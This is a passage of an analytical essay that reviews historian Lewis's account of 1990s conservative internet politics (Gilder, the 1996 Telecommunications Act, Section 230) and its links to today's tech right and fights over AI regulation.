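However, the EFF was less hostile to government than Barlow's rhetoric implied. Kapor and his colleague Jerry Berman wanted public policy, including rules, to secure an open, affordable network on which anyone could publish. The PFF mostly wanted to remove rules. Its manifesto praised Kapor and Berman's vision, in a passage that Elon University reproduces, but argued that forcing telephone and cable companies to build separate networks would delay it.

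### Pornography and the two kinds of moralist

Lewis says the usual story of internet law in the 1990s, in which the Christian right wanted to ban online pornography and libertarians defended free speech, leaves out the conservatives who thought deregulation would improve morals. She describes the split among conservatives in their own terms. A "statist moralist" wanted the government to censor indecent material, while an "anti-statist moralist" agreed that the media were immoral but blamed the small number of companies that controlled them and expected competition to fix this.

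Gilder admitted that an unregulated internet would contain pornography. He thought the existing television industry was worse, because a few networks decided what everyone saw and used that power to promote secular and feminist values. Conservatives often cited *Murphy Brown*, a sitcom that Vice President Dan Quayle criticized in 1992 for its heroine's choice to raise a child alone. Gilder predicted, wrongly as Lewis notes, that if anyone could become a producer, decent entrepreneurs would supply what families wanted and pornography would shrink to a tiny part of the internet.

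The statists won at first, when the Senate voted in June 1995 for the Communications Decency Act, sponsored by the Nebraska Democrat James Exon. The act banned making indecent material available to minors online. Gingrich publicly opposed it as a violation of free speech, which fits Lewis's category. Congress still included the ban in the final law, but the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions in 1997.

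Lewis says the anti-statists gradually persuaded the statists. The courts may have had more influence, because they left the statists little choice. Congress tried again with a narrower law in 1998, which judges also blocked, and in 2000 it required libraries that took certain federal funds to install filters. Many conservatives have since returned to supporting regulation. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

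### From Al Gore's network to the 1996 Act

Lewis's main example of the network's influence is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the first major rewrite of American communications law since 1934. Her story begins with Al Gore, a senator before he became vice president in 1993. Gore's father had championed the interstate highways in Congress, and Gore proposed the information superhighway as his own generation's equivalent. According to Lewis, he first imagined the government building it as a public work and using it to extend the reach of schools and libraries, but he soon gave way to corporate interests.

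*The Moment of Wired* (Streeter, 2005) describes a less radical Gore. The senator's 1991 legislation, which provided $2.9 billion over five years, followed the normal American pattern in which the government pays for risky early research and companies then sell the results. The network was a test bed, and private firms were always supposed to build the large-scale version. Events support Streeter's account, since the National Science Foundation shut down its public backbone in April 1995, ten months before the Act became law, and left the traffic to commercial carriers. Much of the internet's commercialization therefore happened before the Republicans changed the law.

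After Gore's retreat, librarians and public interest groups still campaigned for what they called a public lane on the superhighway. They wanted universal access and a non-commercial space for civic discussion. Lewis, citing the communication scholar Patricia Aufderheide, says one early draft set aside about 20% of the internet for this purpose. This description matches a bill that Senator Daniel Inouye introduced in 1994, which would have reserved up to 20% of the capacity of telecommunications networks for public uses. That capacity was space on the wires of telephone and cable companies, not a share of all websites.

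The House passed its own telecommunications bills by huge majorities in June 1994. The main Senate bill died that September, after the Republican leader, Bob Dole, and the regional telephone companies demanded changes. In November the Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, and in January Gingrich became Speaker. His party then wrote a new bill that relied much more on deregulation.

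Bill Clinton signed the final Act on February 8, 1996. It let telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets and removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own. Clear Channel, which had about 40 stations, owned more than 1,200 within several years. The final Act no longer included the public lane, but the advocates did get discounted telephone and internet service for schools and libraries, through a program that was soon worth up to $2.25 billion a year. Lewis mentions that Gore boasted of the Act's universal service provisions, with some justification.

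### Where Section 230 came from

Section 230 of the Act protects websites from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. If a customer libels a restaurant in an online review, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the review site. Lewis says the conservative network and the EFF helped establish this rule.

The immediate cause was a New York judge's 1995 ruling that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, a rival that did not review what appeared on its service. A company was therefore safer if it left everything up. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote an amendment to remove this penalty for moderating, and the House approved it by 420 votes to 4. The online services wanted the amendment, and legislators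 from both parties saw it as a better answer to pornography than Exon's ban.

The law could have been written without Gilder and the PFF, but their ideas were certainly circulating at the time. In Section 230, Cox and Wyden called for an internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation" and protected companies that remove obscene or otherwise objectionable material. They left businesses and parents to deal with such material, which is what a moralist opposed to state power would want.

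Lewis also argues that Section 230 is wrongly remembered as purely a free speech measure, because it allowed the new public spheres to be primarily commercial. She is right about its effect on companies like Facebook, but it also protects non-profit services, including Wikipedia, which depends on it. The text expressly includes libraries and educational institutions. Section 230 made commercial platforms easier to run, but the lack of a public alternative has more to do with the loss of the public lane and with money.

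### How much the conservatives changed the law

Lewis concedes that telecommunications companies lobbied hard for deregulation and calls this "a massive, massive force". Those companies also funded some of the think tanks she studied, so the influence of the ideas can't be fully separated from the influence of the money. In *Cyberspace Inc and the Robber Baron Age*, Moore (1995) was already suspicious of the manifesto and found its promoters, "both alleged and concealed", revealing.

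The final votes are another reason not to overstate the role of Gilder's circle. The Act passed the House by 414 to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5, and a Democratic president signed it. Telephone companies wanted to sell long-distance service and cable companies wanted to sell telephone service, regardless of their views on the family, so some deregulatory law would probably have passed without the PFF. The conservatives may have had more influence on the details, above all by helping to defeat the public lane once Gingrich controlled the House. They also gave a corporate cause a moral argument. In Gilder's theory, entrepreneurs were the main source of morality, so making the internet more commercial would also improve it morally.

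Streeter offers a rival explanation for why the idea of a free-market internet became so popular. Office workers discovered the internet in 1993, first through email and then through Mosaic, the first successful graphical web browser. They enjoyed knowing about something their bosses did not understand, and *Wired* magazine and Barlow turned this feeling into a romantic story about rebels and pioneers. Major American publications ran 170 articles mentioning the internet in the fall of 1993, up from 22 a year earlier. Dyson and Gilder's manifesto came out the following summer, and Streeter mentions it only briefly. He had argued in an earlier essay, *That Deep Romantic Chasm*, that *Wired* and the EFF made the internet look like a triumph of the market when it owed a great deal to universities and public money.

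Streeter's explanation of the craze fits the timing better, although Gilder had been publishing on the subject for several years by then. Lewis better explains why the enthusiasm was useful to the Republican leadership, which had little interest in the counterculture.

### The claim about Fox News

In the interview, Lewis said that Fox News was "a direct result" of the Act, because Rupert Murdoch could now own both newspapers and television. This is wrong. The rule she seems to have in mind dated from 1975 and barred a company from owning a daily newspaper and a broadcast station in the same market. The Act left it in place, and the Federal Communications Commission did not finally repeal it until 2017. The rule also never applied to Fox News, because a cable channel needs no broadcast license.

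Murdoch already owned a newspaper and a television station in New York, because a 1993 waiver had let him buy back the *New York Post* and keep his station. He announced the news channel on January 30, 1996, two days before Congress passed the Act, and it went on air that October. The Act did help his broadcasting business by raising the share of American homes that one company's stations could reach from 25% to 35%. Lewis's broader point about media concentration holds up much better for radio.

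### What Lewis adds to Fred Turner's history

Turner had already described much of this history, including the alliance between hippies and Republicans, in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). According to a 2007 Masters of Media review, also titled *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, he traced the web's libertarian politics back through Gingrich's alliance with *Wired* to the "New Communalists", the part of the counterculture that left the cities to found communes. *How the Internet Got Its Groove*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls Gingrich the book's key political figure of the 1990s. Turner also discusses Gilder and the PFF.

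Lewis traces the right from Buckley's movement and the backlash against feminism, whereas Turner starts with the counterculture and asks how people who wanted equality ended up allied with Gingrich. The conservatives she studies wanted hierarchy all along and had good reasons of their own to like computers. This makes gender central to her account. It also means that the naivety of former hippies can't fully explain the politics of the commercial internet, although Lewis agrees with Turner that they were naive and notes that their communes had fallen into traditional gender roles too. She appears to have published nothing on eugenics at Stanford, an older part of the region's history.

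After studying the public lane and other defeated proposals, Lewis no longer takes for granted that a few businessmen should own the places where people discuss politics, or that librarians should have such a small part in finding information online. In her interview with MIT Comparative Media Studies/Writing, she asked "what would a different internet look like" if its builders had put the public interest ahead of commerce.

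## From the 1990s to today's tech right and the politics of AI

Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other technology executives sat in front of Trump's proposed cabinet at his inauguration in January 2025. Two days later, in Democracy Now!'s *Tech’s Rightward Drift*, the host asked Lewis how an industry that few people once associated with the right had changed so much. Lewis replied that Silicon Valley had contained an important right-wing strain for decades, and that this strain was now "reaching an apex, rather than emerging out of nowhere". She made the same case that month in a *Guardian* essay, "‘Headed for technofascism’: the rightwing roots of Silicon Valley".

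In her interviews, Lewis argues that the tech industry's turn to Trump is not an anomaly. She says that by the 1990s Gilder and his allies had a well-developed reactionary ideology whose hero was the technology entrepreneur, and that people and institutions close to them carried it forward. Individual entrepreneurs now run the big platforms, she adds, as the ideology prescribed.

The evidence for the 1990s ideology is good. PERC, a political economy research center in London, shares Lewis's view of Gilder and treats him as the standout example of a technology guru with close ties to the American free-market movement. Lewis told The Ink that Silicon Valley businessmen were already "deeply enmeshed" with right-wing media and think tanks in the 1980s and 1990s.

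A young engineer in 1998 could also have absorbed outlooks other than Gilder's. The British critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a "Californian Ideology" that mixed the counterculture with free-market economics, which Tech Policy Press considers still thriving 30 years later. *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025) traces today's libertarian attitudes to AI back to the 1990s, when many people believed that networks would free self-reliant individuals from old institutions. Neither account depends on Gilder's opinions about women. A writer in Fortune (2026) remembers a more idealistic Valley, where start-ups normally had a mission besides profit.

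### Andreessen, Prager and Musk as heirs

Marc Andreessen is Lewis's best link between the two periods. She told Tech Won't Save Us that he worked "quite closely with Gilder in the late 90s", but gave no details. He later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and in 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which calls for faster technological development. González notes in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* that the manifesto's closing list of "patron saints" includes Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism. Gilder is also on the list, which is more direct evidence for Lewis. However, the list has several dozen names, including Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol, and Andreessen may admire Gilder's economics without sharing his views on the family. Andreessen also supported Democratic candidates for years, which would be unusual for someone carrying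 Gilder's politics forward.

Gilder's influence on Dennis Prager is clearer. Lewis adds that before founding PragerU, Prager worked with some of the conservative organizations that went online early. But PragerU's audience is conservative, so its history is little evidence of what technology founders believed.

Lewis's example of an owner is Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022. In her view, Gilder's circle wanted to deregulate the internet "so that it could be run by entrepreneurs", and Musk's Twitter, which follows the whims of one billionaire, shows what that looks like. She describes no personal connection between Musk and Gilder, so the case here depends on resemblance alone. That resemblance is partial, because Gilder expected networks to take media power away from a few owners. Newspaper barons were also imposing their whims on the public long before the internet.

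### An industry that mostly supported Democrats

A 2026 Compact review of six books about the tech right gives figures that complicate Lewis's account. In 2016, 80% of technology chief executives donated to Hillary Clinton or her aligned committees, and the industry's employees gave her $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. In a 2017 survey of 600 members of the technology elite, only 8% said they had voted for Trump. Employees' politics have changed little since then. According to González, only about 30% of the region's tech workers voted for Trump in 2024.

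Lewis told Democracy Now! that the Obama administration was very welcoming to Silicon Valley, so companies could do what they wanted, and the public mistook this "symbiosis" for left-wing conviction. When regulators began to push back, the companies looked for another partner. This explains how an executive could support Obama and later Trump without changing his aims. But it suggests that his main aim was light regulation, which he could want without caring whether women returned to the home.

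Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, voted Republican in every presidential election from 1972 to 1984, according to The New York Review of Books. Its leading Republicans included David Packard of Hewlett-Packard, who had grown rich in the Cold War economy, and Ed Zschau, an entrepreneur who led the campaign to cut the capital gains tax. This history supports Lewis's claim that the Valley was never simply left-wing, but it offers less support for her emphasis on gender, because these men cared most about taxes and defense.

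Adrian Daub, a Stanford professor who has also written about Gilder, makes a narrower claim, which the voting figures don't contradict. In Straight White American Jesus' *Governing Without Accountability* (2026), he argues that a small class of billionaires, including Andreessen, Musk and Peter Thiel, became more radical while the technology world as a whole did not. Lewis's historical work fits this claim well, since Gilder wrote about exceptional founders and said little about their employees.

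### Ideas, money and unruly employees

Venture capitalists had several material reasons to leave the Democrats. The New York Review of Books reported in September 2024 that their funds had raised a record $173 billion in 2022 and then 60% less in 2023. Interest rates had risen, and Biden's antitrust policy discouraged large companies from buying start-ups. Such sales are one of the main ways these investors get their money back. His securities regulator cracked down on cryptocurrency, and his 2023 executive order on AI required developers of large models to share safety test results with the government. He also proposed a minimum income tax of 25% on households worth more than $100 million, which would have counted gains on shares they had not yet sold. Andreessen called the tax "the final straw".

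Lewis accepts much of this. When Democracy Now! asked her whether Biden's antitrust policy partly explained the shift, she answered "Yes, absolutely." The material account explains why the break came in the early 2020s, which an ideology from the 1990s cannot explain. It explains less well why men who wanted lower taxes and more mergers also campaigned against feminism and diversity programs.

A third explanation is that owners were reacting against their own employees. Alan Craige, who has worked in the industry, describes a revolution "by capital against labour" in *Uncanny Valley* (Dublin Review of Books, 2025). Workers were scarce during the pandemic and had great bargaining power, but they lost it in the layoffs that followed. Justin Gilmore's *Class Struggle and the New Tech Right* (Verso) also points to class conflict. Gilmore thinks greed alone is not an adequate explanation, since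 Biden had promised the rich that nothing would fundamentally change. Iacobo's *Documenting the tech worker movement* (2026) discusses JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's book about the rise and fall of the tech workers' movement.

Andreessen's story fits this explanation. In an interview González quotes, he complained that by 2013 graduates were arriving from Harvard convinced that capitalism, technology and all men were evil. He dates his final decision to May 2024, when he and his partner Ben Horowitz left a White House meeting believing that Biden's staff meant to let only two or three large companies develop advanced AI, under government control.

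The labor explanation and Lewis's overlap more than they seem to. The best-known protest of the period, the Google walkout of 2018, began over the large exit package the company had given Andy Rubin, an executive accused of sexual misconduct. The workers were challenging both their employer and its treatment of women. In an interview with Speaking Out of Place, Lewis called gender "the core of the worldview" she had studied and said everything else emanated from it. That may be true of Gilder, but today's owners' anger at feminism is difficult to separate from their anger at employees who challenge them.

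### From less government to government contracts

Gilder wanted the state to leave entrepreneurs alone, but today's tech right often wants it as a customer. Compact calls the goal "state symbiosis", meaning government contracts, public-private partnerships and favorable treatment for investors. Alex Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, argues that technology companies are obliged to support the state that made their rise possible. Andreessen Horowitz has a fund for companies that serve "the national interest", including defense start-ups. Even Thiel, who once hoped technology would offer an escape from politics, wrote in 2020 that "AI is communist" because it favors large centralized states.

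Lewis does not appear to have answered this objection directly, but her work suggests an answer. In her account, Gilder's circle opposed government mainly because it had authority over entrepreneurs, and a contractor can depend on public money and still be in charge. Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff argue in their book *Muskism* that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, relies on government contracts but makes its own design decisions, and that governments come to depend on it. The conservatives of the 1980s were not consistent about small government either. Lewis notes that Newt Gingrich wanted to use NASA's budget to get people to the moon.

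If the ideology can lose its hostility to government and still count as the same one, as this answer implies, then the only continuity is a belief that exceptional founders should run things. Many people have held that belief without reading Gilder, and it includes much less than the theory of family, religion and enterprise that Lewis found in his books.

### Technofascism and the Italian Futurists

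"Technofascism" is a contested label for authoritarian politics that gives technology and its owners the leading role. The columnist Michael Malone was already warning of its possible rise in 1998 (LSE, 2026), and the title of Lewis's *Guardian* piece echoes his warning. Catherine D'Ignazio, a professor at MIT, defines it as the collusion of large technology firms, right-wing billionaires and tech culture with anti-democratic political agendas. She still considers her definition a work in progress, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

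The word adds a claim about government to Lewis's usual term, "reactionary". Someone can want women back in the home and still accept elections, and nothing Lewis has said about Gilder shows that he wanted to abolish them. The evidence is stronger for later figures such as Thiel, who wrote in 2009, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

The journalist Gil Durán goes further than Lewis. *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes an event with Lewis's former co-author Alice Marwick, where Durán described "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who want to use cryptocurrency and AI to end democracy and the nation state. Compact's reviewer objects that Durán's definition of fascism, which starts from the Italian word for a bundle, would fit many other kinds of regime. The reviewer also doubts that these billionaires endanger the nation state,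 because they sell so much to it.

Lewis said on Tech Won't Save Us that comparing Gilder's circle to a fascist movement could seem "a big leap", but she argued that Andreessen makes the connection himself when he praises the Futurists. His manifesto adapts a passage from Marinetti's, replacing poetry with technology. The borrowing shows that Andreessen admires Marinetti's attitude to machines, but not that he shares Marinetti's politics.

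Historically, the comparison with Futurism supports only part of Lewis's argument. The Futurists show that people can love new machines and still reject equality for women. But Sudbrack (2026) records in *Neo-reactionary Futurism* that they also wanted the state to raise children and hoped to overthrow the Church and the monarchy, whereas Gilder wanted children to grow up in religious families with a father in charge. When Mussolini reconciled with the Church and the king, many Futurist intellectuals became disillusioned and left the fascist cause.

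Sudbrack also describes the German "reactionary modernism" of the early twentieth century, which resembles Gilder's thinking more closely. Its conservative thinkers and engineers treated technology as an expression of national culture and used it to defend tradition, but they were hostile to capitalism and wanted a strong state. Gilder's combination of traditional families, new machines and free markets has no close match in either country.

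### Accelerationists, neoreactionaries and rationalists

Critics of Silicon Valley often mention accelerationism, neoreaction and rationalism together, though the three concern different questions. Accelerationism here means the view that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. Andreessen is its best-known advocate. In 2023, he wrote that the debate over AI guardrails reminded him of earlier fights over content moderation on social media (Fortune, 2023). The word also has a more drastic meaning, and KQED describes accelerationists who want unregulated capitalism to speed up until it produces a new world order.

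Neoreaction is a theory about who should rule. Curtis Yarvin wants to replace democracy with a state run like a company by a chief executive with full control. His proposal to "retire all government employees" resembles what Musk's Department of Government Efficiency tried to do in 2025. JD Vance mentioned Yarvin on a podcast in 2021 before advising Trump to fire every mid-level bureaucrat, in remarks quoted in Chicago Booth's *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?*. The British philosopher Nick Land, another of Andreessen's patron saints, is both a neoreactionary and an accelerationist. But neither position requires the other, since an accelerationist can support democracy and a monarch could decide to slow technology down.

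Rationalists belong to an online and Bay Area movement devoted to better reasoning. Many of them think advanced AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the movement's main forum, LessWrong, has called for an international halt to training the most powerful systems, which puts him at the opposite end of the debate from Andreessen.

People who fear AI do not always oppose building it. The writer Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that it is not uncommon for researchers at AI companies to see something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everybody. Many of them keep working on it because they expect enormous benefits if it goes well. Some scholars group rationalism with several other movements that hope technology will transform humanity. This grouping may help trace shared origins, but it hides the disagreement that matters most for AI policy.

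Lewis has said little about any of these movements. Her 2017 report with Marwick discussed neoreaction and its admirers in the technology industry. She has talked about Andreessen's manifesto but apparently not about accelerationism as a movement, and she seems to have said nothing publicly about the rationalists.

Her one clear public comment on AI policy came in the Democracy Now! interview. Trump had just canceled Biden's executive order on AI and announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build AI infrastructure. Lewis called this "a really big statement" that the administration would deregulate and help "the tech titans who are promoting AI above all else". She singled out Larry Ellison of Oracle as a right-wing force in the Valley since the 1980s. She did not say that Gilder's ideas had influenced the policy.

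### Gilder's doubts about AI

Gilder's own views on AI complicate any direct link between the 1990s and today's enthusiasm for it. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he mocked a future in which most people lie on beaches and collect a guaranteed income while Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, fly off with Musk to another planet. He called this "delusional" and said Google misunderstood the computer science it depended on. In his 2020 book *Gaming AI*, he argued that computers cannot think but can make human workers more productive.

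These doubts follow from Gilder's earlier work. If wealth comes from the entrepreneur's creativity, a machine cannot replace him. A machine that did would make the male breadwinner obsolete, as Gilder feared in the 1970s that feminism and welfare would. Andreessen, Lewis's best example of an heir to Gilder, disagrees with him about AI. In May 2026, Common Dreams reported that Andreessen had explained on a podcast why he considers AI superior to human workers.

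They disagree much less about what governments should do. Someone who believes that computers cannot think has no reason to want laws to stop them from taking over. So the case for continuity is stronger for opposition to regulation than for beliefs about AI.

### A comparison with 1996

In the 1990s, Gilder's circle and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted different societies but agreed on keeping the government out of the internet. Lewis has not applied this history to AI legislation, but it suggests that groups with opposed aims will unite against AI regulation too.

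A speaker in Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026) describes a "Silicon Valley Consensus" in which large cloud companies, venture capitalists, fossil fuel firms and parts of the government have all come to support the pursuit of AI. In the speaker's view, the consensus also includes some people who hope to break up the state and govern the pieces themselves.

The closest parallel to 1996 is the fight over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz and the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi opposed it, as did many open-source programmers and academics, who worried about the freedom to share research. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk supported the bill, so even the most prominent members of the tech right disagreed about it.

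The prediction failed in Congress the next year. House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, as much of the industry wanted. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Groups with opposed aims had united again, this time to defend regulation. Conservative Republicans wanted to protect children, musicians and states' rights, while many Democrats wanted stricter control of the companies.

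Trump has since offered his populist supporters more. His March 2026 plan still sought to override state AI laws, but it included measures on child safety and on the electricity prices that data centers drive up, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Congress made a similar bargain in 1996, when it deregulated telecommunications but also banned indecent material online. The bargain may be harder to keep this time. A columnist in The Japan Times (2025) thought the conflict between technology investors and populists could be one of the deepest in Trump's coalition. The AI those investors fund also now threatens the jobs of the populists' voters.

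The defeat of the public lane in the 1990s and the Senate vote of 2025 suggest that opposed groups unite most easily to block something, because they do not have to agree on what should replace it. People who want new AI laws have a harder task. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, has taken up the warning that AI could escape human control and kill people. The linguist Emily Bender called his remarks "absolutely dreadful" on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by critics of the AI industry who might have welcomed his support.
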